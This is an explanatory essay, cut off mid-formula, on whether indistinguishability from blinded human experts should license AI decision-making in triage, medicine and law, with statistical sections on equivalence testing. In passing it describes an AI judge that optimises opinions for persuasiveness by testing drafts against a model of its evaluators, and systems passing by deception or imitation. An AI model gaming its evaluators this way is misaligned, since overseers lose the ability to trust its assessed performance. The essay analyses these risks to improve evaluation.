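# Indistinguishability from human experts as a test for letting AI make decisions

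## What the criterion asks and where it came from

Indistinguishability from human experts is a proposed standard for when an AI system may make decisions in fields where qualified people disagree about what to do. Experts review a set of decisions without knowing which came from a colleague and which from the AI. The system meets the standard if they cannot tell the two apart and would trust the AI as readily as the human. Researchers have proposed or tried parts of this procedure in battlefield triage, intensive care and emergency medicine.

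The criterion is for decisions that lack a ground truth, meaning an agreed right answer to score them against. Most tests of AI have a ground truth. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which introduced a set of triage scenarios for language models, contrasts medical exam-style questions, which have known answers, with triage, which often has no right answer.

### A triage case without an answer key

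After a robbery, a medic reaches two wounded people, the thief and a bystander who tried to stop the thief. The medic can treat only one at a time, and the thief's wounds look slightly more urgent. Of a hundred qualified triage experts who read the case, sixty would treat the thief first, because they think urgency alone should set the order. The other forty would treat the bystander first, because they think the difference in urgency is too small to set the order and that conduct should decide it instead.

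The hundred experts are imaginary, but the casualties are drawn from *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering language models towards chosen values. In that paper, a model set to weigh "moral desert" chose to treat the bystander first. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, reports that medics in a British-American trial in October 2025 faced similar choices, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first.

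Such splits are not rare in medicine either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a stated requirement. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them, even though most cases had only two or three graders. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, so a few unusually strict or lenient doctors do not explain the disagreement. After allowing for both the physician and the requirement, 81.8% of the variation remained.

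The same analysis is a reason to be careful before calling a split case unanswerable. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical ambiguity did not raise them. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation, so the finding is weak evidence on its own. Still, experts sometimes split because they lack information. If one blood-pressure reading would bring the forty experts into agreement, the thief case had an answer, and the experts lacked the fact they needed to find it.

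Suppose, though, that the experts remain split even when they know all the facts. Ordinary accuracy scoring needs an answer key, usually made by majority vote, which here makes "thief first" correct. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an expert's expected accuracy then equals the share of experts who back the majority answer, here 60%. On a hundred such cases, the chance that an expert scores 80 or more is about 1.6 in 100,000. When nine in ten experts agree, the chance is 99%.

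The table below applies this reasoning to four ways of deciding the thief case. The last column gives the best success rate a judge could achieve in telling whether a verdict came from that decision-maker or from an expert. The judge sees one verdict and knows how the experts split and how the decision-maker tends to decide. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Way of deciding | Matches the majority answer | Matches one expert drawn at random | Judge names the source correctly |
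|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat the thief first | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Ask an expert drawn at random | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| Roll a die weighted 60 to 40 | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 55% |

A system that always treats the thief first gets a perfect score, well above the scores of the experts whose votes determined the answer key. Scoring against a single expert's answers is no better, because a real expert then scores only two points above a coin flip.

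Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-rays. They used five radiologists' labels as the answer key and tested three other radiologists against it. The three averaged 95% accuracy on images where all five agreed and 63% where the five split three to two. On one task, spotting support devices, the three radiologists' F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed findings and false alarms) was 0.98 on the unanimous images and 0.72 on the split ones. Four AI models stayed near 0.76 on both, so they looked better than the radiologists only where the key was least reliable.

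*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) adds that an answer key decided by vote favours models that happen to match it over models that report realistic uncertainty. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Mermel (2021) argues that researchers without a proper reference standard should use the term "agreement" instead of "accuracy".

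### Agreement, indistinguishability and equal trust

Discussions of this subject often confuse three standards, which are agreement, indistinguishability and equal trust. A system agrees with experts when its choices match those of the majority or of individual experts. It is indistinguishable from them when evaluators who do not know the source of a decision identify it no better than chance, within a stated margin. It has equal trust when those evaluators accept its decisions as readily as a human expert's, or would be as willing to delegate to it.

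A system can pass one of these and fail another. The rule "always treat the thief first" agrees perfectly with the majority, yet a judge who knows the rule can pick it out 70% of the time, because real experts choose the bystander in four cases out of ten. A judge cannot pick out the weighted die by its choices, but it agrees with the majority no more often than an expert does. Trust can differ from both agreement and indistinguishability. Evaluators might recognise an AI's treatment plans immediately, because a tired human would not check so many things, and prefer them for that reason. They might also be unable to tell a mediocre system from mediocre doctors and refuse to delegate to either.

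Some researchers deliberately test the standards separately. *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage* (Logan Ellis, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians and two software tools rank the same emergency patients. The main analysis measures how closely each tool's ranking follows the clinicians' consensus. A separate analysis checks whether the tool stands out from the individual clinicians, who also depart from the consensus to some degree.

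That second comparison uses a reference distribution, which is the spread of decisions that qualified experts make on the same cases. For the thief, it is 60 to 40. The idea is familiar in medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in different places. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues give a simple version in *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance*, which doesn't require anyone to decide where the edge really is. They take the average difference between the software's outline and each expert's outline, then subtract the average difference between the experts' own outlines. A result near zero means that the software is no further from the experts than they are from one another.

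### Verdicts, processes and consequences

A verdict is the option chosen, such as "thief first." The process is how the decision-maker arrived at it, and the consequence is what happens because of it, such as who lives, who loses a leg and who dies waiting. The weighted die's verdicts match the experts' distribution exactly, but its process ignores everyone's wounds. On a mixed set of cases with the same 60-40 split, following the die could mean treating the wrong person first every time the facts mattered, and counting verdicts would not reveal it.

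A rationale, the reasons presented with a verdict, may differ from the process that produced the verdict, in people as well as machines. Someone could choose each verdict by rolling a die and still attach a sensible paragraph about blood loss. Evaluators who read rationales may also respond to surface style, the wording, length, tone and format that can change while the verdict stays the same.

Consequences are a separate problem. They appear late, and the medic sees only those of the choice actually made. If the medic treats the thief first and the bystander dies, nobody learns what would have happened in the opposite order.

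There is a similar distinction between trust and trustworthiness. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. (DARPA is the US defence department's research agency, and In the Moment is its programme on AI for battlefield triage.) Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that willingness, and people have delegated to many decision-makers who were not trustworthy. DARPA recognises the difference in *When Should Machines Decide?*, a podcast page that describes the goal as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". A blinded delegation experiment measures willingness, but other evidence is needed to show whether the system deserves it.

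### From the imitation game to MYCIN

The idea of hiding a machine's identity from a judge goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less vague one, and began with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must say which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and compared error rates by asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

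The better-known number in Turing's paper comes from a forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Some later researchers have turned this into a pass mark. *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* concluded that its model had passed because two physicians took its clinical notes for human work more than 30% of the time. Under that rule, a model can pass even if judges correctly identify it in two cases out of three. A better argument, closer to the one Turing proposed, is that the physicians were about as likely to label the machine's notes as human (63.3%) as they were the notes that humans had written (61.7%).

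Turing's interrogator needed no expertise, and the game doesn't reward good answers as such. One of the sample questions in Turing's paper asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is wrong by 100. A slow mistake in arithmetic helps a machine pass for a person, but it is undesirable in a medic.

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) used experts to judge a program they had written to simulate a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists interviewed the program and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf then mailed the paired transcripts to other psychiatrists, telling them that one of each pair came from a computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 identified it correctly. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, Colby and Hilf also tried computer scientists, of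 whom 32 out of 67 were right, so both groups' results were close to chance.

The program behind those results picked its replies from stock lists, guided by three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if the judges could question it themselves. The near-chance result therefore depended heavily on what the judges saw, and it was little evidence of whether the program's process resembled a patient's.

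Unlike those two experiments, the work on MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, concerned decisions that people would act on. An earlier evaluation of MYCIN had been hard to interpret, partly because the reviewers knew which advice was the program's and partly because the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tried to address both problems in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*.

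The MYCIN study collected ten prescriptions for each of ten hard meningitis cases: one from MYCIN, the one the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then rated all hundred. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the raters did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, raters first wrote their own treatment, then classed every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

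The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists, 62.5% for the best specialist, and 30% for the student. Blinding removed the raters' prejudice about computers, but they still disagreed about how to treat meningitis. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the raters had done. The other four, who had added a second drug, rejected its prescription.

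*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited reprint of the paper by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, also reports whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified, a check that did not rest on opinion. MYCIN's prescriptions would have worked in all ten cases. So would the treatments actually given, despite their lower approval rating. The faculty member with the second-highest approval rating chose a treatment that would not have covered the organism in one case. Expert approval and effective cover were related but separate, and ten cases are too few to say how closely they were related.

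The MYCIN study, often the model for later work, measured acceptance under source blinding: evaluators judged decisions without knowing whether a human or a machine had made them. It tested equal trust rather than indistinguishability, because the evaluators were not asked to guess which decisions came from a computer.

Two current projects apply the idea differently. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) outlines In the Moment, in which triage professionals see unlabelled decisions and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Pennsylvania's Clinician Turing Test, in which intensive-care clinicians judge whether a treatment plan came from an AI or from real clinicians.

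### The criterion stated

The criterion combines these two requirements and applies to a given class of decisions. The evaluators are qualified experts who had no part in building the AI system. They see the same case information with decisions from the system and from human experts, in a common format and without source labels. The system passes for that class if the evaluators identify the source no better than chance, within a margin fixed in advance, and accept the system's decisions, or would delegate to it, at a rate no more than a fixed margin below the rate for human experts.

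The margins matter because a small study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test instead requires researchers to show statistically that the evaluators' success rate differs from chance by less than a margin fixed in advance. The criterion's wording doesn't specify whether experts see only the verdicts or the rationales too. MYCIN's raters saw only prescriptions, and a system that passes under those conditions might not pass if it also had to give its reasons.

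What a pass permits also matters a great deal. Gazola and colleagues treat a pass as a "preclinical signal" that can justify further study in real clinical settings, much as Yu and colleagues called for investigation in the clinic after MYCIN performed well. Used this way, the criterion is an early screen, and if a bad system passes, the next trial can still catch the error.

The more ambitious use treats passing the test as sufficient grounds for autonomy. In the Moment does aim at autonomy. Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* quotes the programme announcement, which refers to "human off-the-loop decision-making" and the "fielding" of algorithmic decision-makers. The announcement describes where the research should lead, but DARPA does not claim in it that a blinded test would be enough to get there. If someone did rely on the test alone, a system that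 passed by mistake, such as the weighted die with a well-written paragraph attached to each roll, would treat casualties without a later trial to catch the error.

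## Arguments for and against judging a decision-maker by comparison with experts

The case for letting a blinded test determine who may make decisions is that armies and hospitals already authorize medics based on their observed performance, without examining their inner thought processes. Instructors watch a medic handle some cases, senior colleagues say whether they would want to work alongside the medic, and an authority issues a certificate. After that, the medic chooses whether to treat a thief or a bystander with no one checking the decision.

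As explicit premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human experts earn the right to make contested decisions through observed performance and the opinion of their peers.
2. Nobody inspects the process by which they reach their verdicts.
3. A machine should face a stricter standard only if it differs from human experts in some way that matters to the decisions.
4. Once blinded experts have found the machine's decisions as good as their colleagues', no such difference remains.
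5. So a machine that passes a blinded comparison has earned the same right.

The first two premises are roughly true, and the third is hard to reject without simply preferring humans. Most of the disagreement is about whether passing the test rules out every difference that matters.

### Volokh's case for AI judges

Volokh (2019), a legal scholar, gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Chief Justice Robots*. He argues that if a program's rulings are good enough, courts should in principle accept it as a judge, however it arrives at them. In his "Modified John Henry Test", named after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, a program and, say, ten average human performers each carry out ten tasks. A panel of experts evaluates the work without knowing which performer is the computer, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average human.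 The standard is the average of the people the program would replace, so a program meant for the Supreme Court has to match experienced appellate judges.

On questions of law, the panel measures persuasion. Each evaluator asks whether the written opinion led them to agree with the ruling, not just to admire the writing. Volokh chose this measure because observers disagree about which rulings are fair or correct, and because it would be odd to tell a judge, "You keep convincing me that you are right, but you are bad at judging." The evaluators don't have to guess which opinions the program wrote, so the program can pass this test of equal trust even if they recognize its style.

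For disputes about facts, such as which witness lied, Volokh would test the program's accuracy instead of its persuasiveness. The program and the human judges decide test cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later. If the program does as well as the humans on those, Volokh sees no reason to trust it less on cases where nobody knows the truth. The same approach would suit triage, where some cases have a ground truth and only the rest need a panel's opinion.

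Volokh would give a program permission to decide cases the way a law firm promotes a junior lawyer to partner. Partners review the junior's drafts one by one until they decide on the promotion, and that single judgement replaces the case-by-case review. The program would first draft opinions for human judges, who would find that they almost never had to change them. It could also settle disputes between businesses that had agreed to use it. The blinded test is therefore only part of the evidence Volokh has in mind, and the article gives less support than its title suggests for relying on that test alone.

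One problem with Volokh's design is that the AI judge would optimise for persuasiveness, which is also what the panel measures. The program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, predicts how persuasive each would be, and issues the one it rates highest. Volokh's safeguard is to recruit retired judges for the panel, because they have spent decades resisting lawyers' attempts to manipulate them. Their experience should protect against the tricks lawyers use, but it is less reassuring against a program that can test thousands of drafts on a model of a retired judge, which no lawyer has been able to do.

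### The moral Turing test

Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a similar test for ethics in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) to get around disagreement about ethical standards. In their moral Turing test, an interrogator discusses only moral questions with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot identify it more often than by chance. Because talking about morality is different from acting on it, they also considered a version in which the interrogator reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with identifying details removed.

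A machine can fail either version of the test by being better than the human. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) explains that the proposal addressed this with a comparative test, in which the judge says which of the two responded more morally instead of guessing the source. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. The distinction mattered in the paper's own experiment, where participants preferred a language model's moral explanations to students' but could also tell them apart.

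The comparative test only partly avoids the problem of moral disagreement. If evaluators of the thief case accept only the verdict they would have given, the figures in the earlier table become approval ratings of 60% for a machine that always treats the thief first and 52% for an expert drawn at random. When experts legitimately differ, a higher approval rating may therefore mean only that a system is more conventional than the human experts.

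### Identical answers from a different process

The philosopher Ned Block makes the best-known argument against judging by behaviour alone in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine built to pass an hour-long typed conversation. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, and a large team of programmers writes down every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

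Block imagines a lookup machine that answers sensibly whatever the interrogator types. He nevertheless gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He also imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. It would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. The objection to the lookup machine is that it has no way to work out an answer nobody has already supplied, not that its process differs from ours.

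Block's machine has a stored answer for every possible case, so a hospital that cared only about verdicts could safely use a medical version. A version someone could actually build would be dangerous because it would have good stored answers for some cases and make crude guesses about the rest. Suppose ten facts about a casualty determine the right treatment and each fact can take four values. There are then about a million possible cases, and a test with 200 cases covers roughly one in five thousand of them. A system could store sound answers to the familiar cases, pass the test on those, and guess badly in the field. Its verdicts on the 200 cases would match a competent medic's, and only the difference in how they reached those verdicts would explain why they disagreed on the next case.

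Block makes the same point with a smaller example. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who studied Jones's moves would see grandmaster chess, but if one of the grandmasters left, Jones would not know what to play.

Language models have shown something similar. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's and OpenAI's GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in 30 of the scenarios to alter their meaning. People gave an average rating of −2.94, clearly immoral, to cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him". When the purpose became "to shave him", their rating rose to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also rated closing a lift door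 on an elderly mosquito nearly as immoral as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current systems make such mistakes. They do show that a model can agree closely with experts on familiar cases and still miss the one word that decides a case.

The best reply to Block is that the lookup table would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and answers that the machine needs only to be logically possible. A logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but a hospital has to choose among machines that exist. If no real machine can store all the answers, one that keeps doing well on new and varied cases must have a more general way of finding answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive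 Science's *The Turing Test* describes a similar "inductive view" of Turing's game, on which success is evidence about how the machine works inside. Block accepts that we normally judge intelligence by performance and insists only that performance can mislead.

The strength of the evidence from passing such a test depends on the cases. Passing two hundred variations on a published scenario is weak evidence, but a pass is much stronger evidence if the evaluators write the cases after the developers have finished the system and change details that should change the verdict.

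### Imitation and accountable design

In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz argue against basing a test on imitation, because a machine could pass by deception or despite poor reasoning. They prefer verification, in which the system is designed to represent explicitly the norms it decides by, so that other people can check its behaviour against them. If such a system treated the wrong casualty first, an investigator could find the norm responsible and change it, which might not be possible with a system that merely resembled a good medic.

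But verification needs an agreed norm, and in the contested cases the experts disagree about the norm. An engineer could verify that a system always treats the more urgent casualty first, and forty of the hundred experts would still object to what it did to the bystander. Verification shows that a system follows its rule, and a panel of peers can judge whether that rule is acceptable. Arnold and Scheutz have a stronger case if they are asking for verification in addition to peer approval. If experts trust two systems equally, the one whose decisions an investigator can trace is the better one to have after an accident.

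A more recent version of the worry concerns language models. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that performance is producing morally acceptable answers, while competence is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Its answers alone may not show whether it is reasoning about the question or, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, reproducing patterns from its training data.

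This is close to Block's argument, with training data in place of the programmers' table. It also has a practical motive. An article by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works, gives the example of an AI system that decides who receives an organ transplant. It quotes the paper's claim that proof of competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A hospital can therefore take the facsimile problem seriously without any view about whether machines truly understand, because it needs to know whether a system that answers well on the test will also answer well on the ward.

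Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges are undesirable in principle. Even if an AI accurately predicted how a good judge would rule, its prediction would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

Volokh replies to this kind of objection by imagining two artificial judges. Judge Hal applies programmed rules of law, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedents. If experts find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby. Volokh adds that human judges are not so different from Robby, since they often cannot say with confidence why they believed a witness, and they compose an explanation afterwards.

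That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unfamiliar process makes a sound ruling worthless. It is a weaker answer to Haas and colleagues, who worry that the process may stop producing sound rulings when the cases change. But their own remedy relies largely on behaviour. They recommend combining confirmatory evaluations with adversarial ones, which are designed to make a mere imitation fail. A blinded comparison could include such adversarial cases and give the same ones to the human experts. Much of the dispute would then be about how to choose the cases rather than whether to compare machines with experts.

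### When the experts are wrong

Better test cases do not help if the experts are wrong. Suppose medics judge blood loss mainly by blood pressure, but in fit young casualties the pressure stays normal until shortly before they collapse. Every expert then puts these casualties too far down the queue for treatment. Suppose also that ten out of a hundred test cases involve such a casualty, and that the experts agree and are right on the other ninety.

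One AI system copies the experts on all hundred cases, including the ten they get wrong. Another matches them on the other ninety and corrects their error on those ten. The evaluators make the same error as their colleagues and accept only the verdicts they would have given themselves. As in the earlier table for the thief, the judge who identifies which decision-maker gave a verdict sees one verdict and knows how each decision-maker tends to decide.

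| | Copies the experts' error | Corrects the error |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are in fact right | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Decisions the evaluators accept | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Judge names the source correctly | 50% | 55% |

If the test allowed a margin of five points on acceptance, it would pass the worse system because that system shares the experts' mistakes, and fail the better one because it no longer makes them.

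Volokh defends the low bar with the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion", under which a machine has to match only the people it would replace, just as a self-driving car has to match only ordinary drivers. Patients of the copying system would fare no worse than they do now, and might fare better overall if it were cheaper or available in more places. This argument is persuasive when the system is first used but less so ten years later, because human practice changes. A medic might treat young casualties earlier than usual, notice that more of them live, and tell the others. If the copying system had taken over every post, no medics would be left to discover such improvements.

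Kieffaber (2025) observes in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy* that the best human chess player could face the strongest engine ten thousand times without managing a draw. An expert could presumably identify the engine by the quality of its play, so it would fail a test of indistinguishability. This isn't a problem in chess, because the result of the game shows who played better. Triage experts have no such result to show whether a surprising decision is brilliant or wrong.

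The comparative moral Turing test drops the requirement of indistinguishability, but this helps only when evaluators can recognise the better decision once they see it. Sometimes an explanation would let them do so. If the correcting system explained that blood pressure is misleading in fit young patients, an expert could check the claim and change their mind. This supports Volokh's insistence on written opinions. But a persuasive explanation can also convince experts that a bad decision is good. When they cannot tell whether this has happened, only the consequences for patients can show whether the decision was good.

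Block noticed that judges may reject an intelligent machine because it has a "machinish" style, or accept a mindless one. An example of the second error is Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Expert evaluators should do better, and Volokh points out that we also rely on fallible evaluators when we choose human judges. He thinks that without an objective measure, the best we can do is choose evaluators we trust. That justifies using a panel, but it gives no reason to stop looking for an objective measure once the system is in use.

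### What experts assume about their colleagues

The argument from licensing also leaves out much of what examiners know about a human candidate before the examination. The candidate has attended a similar medical school, has treated patients under supervision, and understands without being told that a mosquito's age is irrelevant. A person who handles two hundred difficult cases well will almost certainly handle the easy ones, so examiners can use those two hundred cases to draw a conclusion about thousands of others. The beard and mosquito examples suggest that the same inference can fail for a machine.

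Kerr and Mathen raised a related objection in an unpublished 2014 paper, which Volokh quotes. They argued that an AI judge could not truly follow rules, because it would have had no childhood, adolescence or early adulthood and so would not share the social history that gives legal rules their meaning. Volokh replies that it doesn't matter whether the machine truly follows rules, as long as experts find its opinions consistent with them. Even if Volokh is right, shared history still matters as evidence, because it justifies drawing broad conclusions from a short examination. Without it, examiners need a longer and more varied one.

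Comparison with experts also assumes that the decision-maker can be held liable. A doctor who makes a reckless decision may lose a licence, a job or a lawsuit, which encourages care even when no examiner is present. An AI system has none of these to lose. In Volokh's view, a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility are valuable only as means to good rulings, so other means could replace them. A machine also lacks some of the temptations that liability exists to restrain, since it has no friends among the lawyers and does not run for election. These are fair points, but a blinded test cannot show that anything has replaced liability. Someone still has to decide who pays when the system is wrong and who has the power to withdraw it.

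Comparing average performance also fails to show whether mistakes are likely to happen together. Suppose a hundred hospitals each receive one patient with the same rare condition. If each hospital has its own doctor, with an independent 5% chance of making a serious mistake, about five patients will suffer one, and the chance that twenty or more do is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that every hospital uses the same AI system, which has a 5% chance of handling this condition wrongly every time and otherwise handles it correctly. The expected number of mistakes is still five, so a comparison of averages would rate the system and the doctors as equal, but there is now a 5% chance that all hundred patients are harmed.

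Real doctors read the same textbooks, so their mistakes are not independent, and the contrast with a single AI system is overstated. An engineer can also correct one system everywhere at once, whereas retraining a hundred doctors takes years. But the correction can begin only after someone notices the fault, and a test that mixes the affected medical condition with a hundred others may never reveal it.

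Some people would object to a machine having authority, whatever its error rate. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) warns that AI adjudication could make the legal system harder to understand and more alienating. Volokh concedes that the public's refusal to accept a certain kind of judge may be reason enough not to appoint one. A blinded panel cannot resolve this objection, because it evaluates decisions without knowing which came from a machine, and these people object to the decision-maker being a machine.

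More testing is the natural remedy for the other differences, and machines are unusually easy to test. Volokh notes that a program can be given the same facts twice, with only the defendant's race changed and no memory of the first hearing, which no one could reliably arrange with a human judge. Formal examinations throughout a career might also demoralise people, a problem Volokh does not expect with AI judges. Stricter examinations for machines are therefore easier to justify than the argument from licensing implies, because a short examination reveals less about a machine than about a doctor, and a longer one costs less to run.

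## How indistinguishability is measured and what a passed test rules out

The smaller the difference a test must detect, the more answers it needs. When Colby and Hilf asked 41 psychiatrists which of two transcripts came from the researchers' program, 21 chose correctly, about as many as would be expected from guessing. That result is also compatible with any true success rate from about 36% to 66%. If psychiatrists in general could identify the program 60% of the time, an ordinary significance test on 41 of them would fail to detect this about four times in five.

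### Why finding no difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only when the data would be surprising if it were true. A small study rarely produces such data, so the test usually doesn't reject the assumption, even if it is false. Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, warn that a negative result in a conventional two-sided test does not prove that two treatments are equivalent.

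Finding no statistically significant difference between a model and experts does not show that there is none. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* tests a model for detecting rectal tumours growing into nearby veins. The study found no statistically significant difference between the model's agreement with senior radiologists and the seniors' agreement with mid-level colleagues (p = 0.074, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Those figures are consistent with a true difference anywhere from slightly below zero to about twice the one observed.

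DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) wanted cheap language models to grade an AI coach for dental hygiene students. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, they kept a grader on a given measure if the confidence interval for its difference from a baseline included zero. The baseline was the agreement between two commercial models. They state that this is "not evidence of equivalence", and the rule does little harm as a filter before expert review. It would be a bad standard for deployment, because testing fewer cases widens the interval and makes it more likely to include zero, so a grader would pass most easily in a very small study.

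### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, researchers start from the opposite assumption, that evaluators can tell the sources apart, and need evidence to reject it. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure. *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for SAS statistical software, describes this method for a single proportion such as identification accuracy.

The researchers first fix a margin, say 45% to 55%. They test two claims separately, that the true accuracy is below 45% and that it is above 55%. The system passes only if they can reject both claims, each at the 5% level. They don't have to split the 5% between the two tests, because at most one of the claims can be true and so at most one can be wrongly rejected. In practice, they check that the whole 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies between 45% and 55%.

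The lower limit is needed because evaluators who do worse than chance, such as those who are right only 30% of the time, can still tell the sources apart quite well. They have mistaken which is which, perhaps because they expect an AI to be less thorough than a doctor.

The sample size follows from the margin. Suppose the true accuracy is exactly 50% and the researchers want an 80% chance of passing the system. The formula in the SAS manual then gives

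0.25 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.05)² ≈ 857 independent judgements.

The 0.25 is the variance of a guess that has a 50% chance of being right, 1.645 comes from the 5% error level, 1.282 comes from the 80% power, and 0.05 is the distance from 50% to either limit. With 857 judgements, the system passes if the evaluators get between 410 and 447 right. With fewer than about 270, the system cannot pass even if exactly half the answers are right, because the confidence interval is wider than the range between the two limits.

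| Margin around 50% | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 215 |
| 5 points either way | 857 |
| 2.5 points either way | 3,426 |
| 1 point either way | 21,410 |

These figures assume that the system is indistinguishable from the experts. If the judges' true accuracy is 52%, which is still within the five-point margin, the system needs about 1,700 judgements to have an 80% chance of passing. Any study of this kind, including the University of Pennsylvania's Clinician Turing Test, must either accept a loose margin or use a great deal of clinicians' time.

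The second half of the criterion, equal trust, needs only a one-sided test, because it isn't a problem if evaluators accept the AI's decisions more often than a human's. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* (2005) recommends specifying the margin in the protocol beforehand, then checking that the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the right side of it. Suppose evaluators accept 60% of decisions from either source and the margin is five points. At the same 5% error and 80% power as before, the study needs about 1,190 ratings of the AI and the same number of the human experts. By comparison, the 65% approval for MYCIN, the antibiotics program, came from 80 ratings.

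### When judgements are not independent

Twenty clinicians who each judge 43 decisions produce 860 judgements, but these are not independent. Some clinicians are better at spotting machines than others, so one clinician's answers resemble one another. Even if the correlation between two answers from the same clinician is only 0.05, the variance of the average is 1 + 42 × 0.05 = 3.1 times what it would be for independent answers. The 860 judgements are then worth about 277 independent ones, which leaves the system almost no chance of passing.

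The study needs more clinicians, about 62 if each still judges 43 decisions. Showing the twenty clinicians more decisions would not be enough, because with this correlation their judgements can never count as more than 20 / 0.05 = 400 independent ones.

In an extreme case, half the clinicians on a panel are right 70% of the time and the other half 30%, so the average is 50% even though every clinician can tell the sources apart. Researchers should therefore report each clinician's accuracy as well as the average.

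Judgments also cluster by case. If every clinician sees the same twenty cases and the AI makes an odd decision in one, the whole panel may notice it. Radiologists have long run studies in which many readers assess many scans, and *Hypothesis Testing in Noninferiority and Equivalence MRMC ROC Studies* adapts the standard methods for such studies to equivalence testing.

### The best accuracy any judge could achieve

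A panel's accuracy depends on the panel as well as on the system. Using the perfect judge from the earlier tables separates the two effects. This judge sees one decision, which is equally likely to come from either source, and knows how often each source would make it.

Let h(x) be the probability that an expert makes decision x, and a(x) the probability that the AI does. The judge's best strategy is to name whichever source makes that decision more often, and it succeeds with probability

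½ Σ max(h(x), a(x)).

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Since the probabilities for each source add up to 1, the expression becomes

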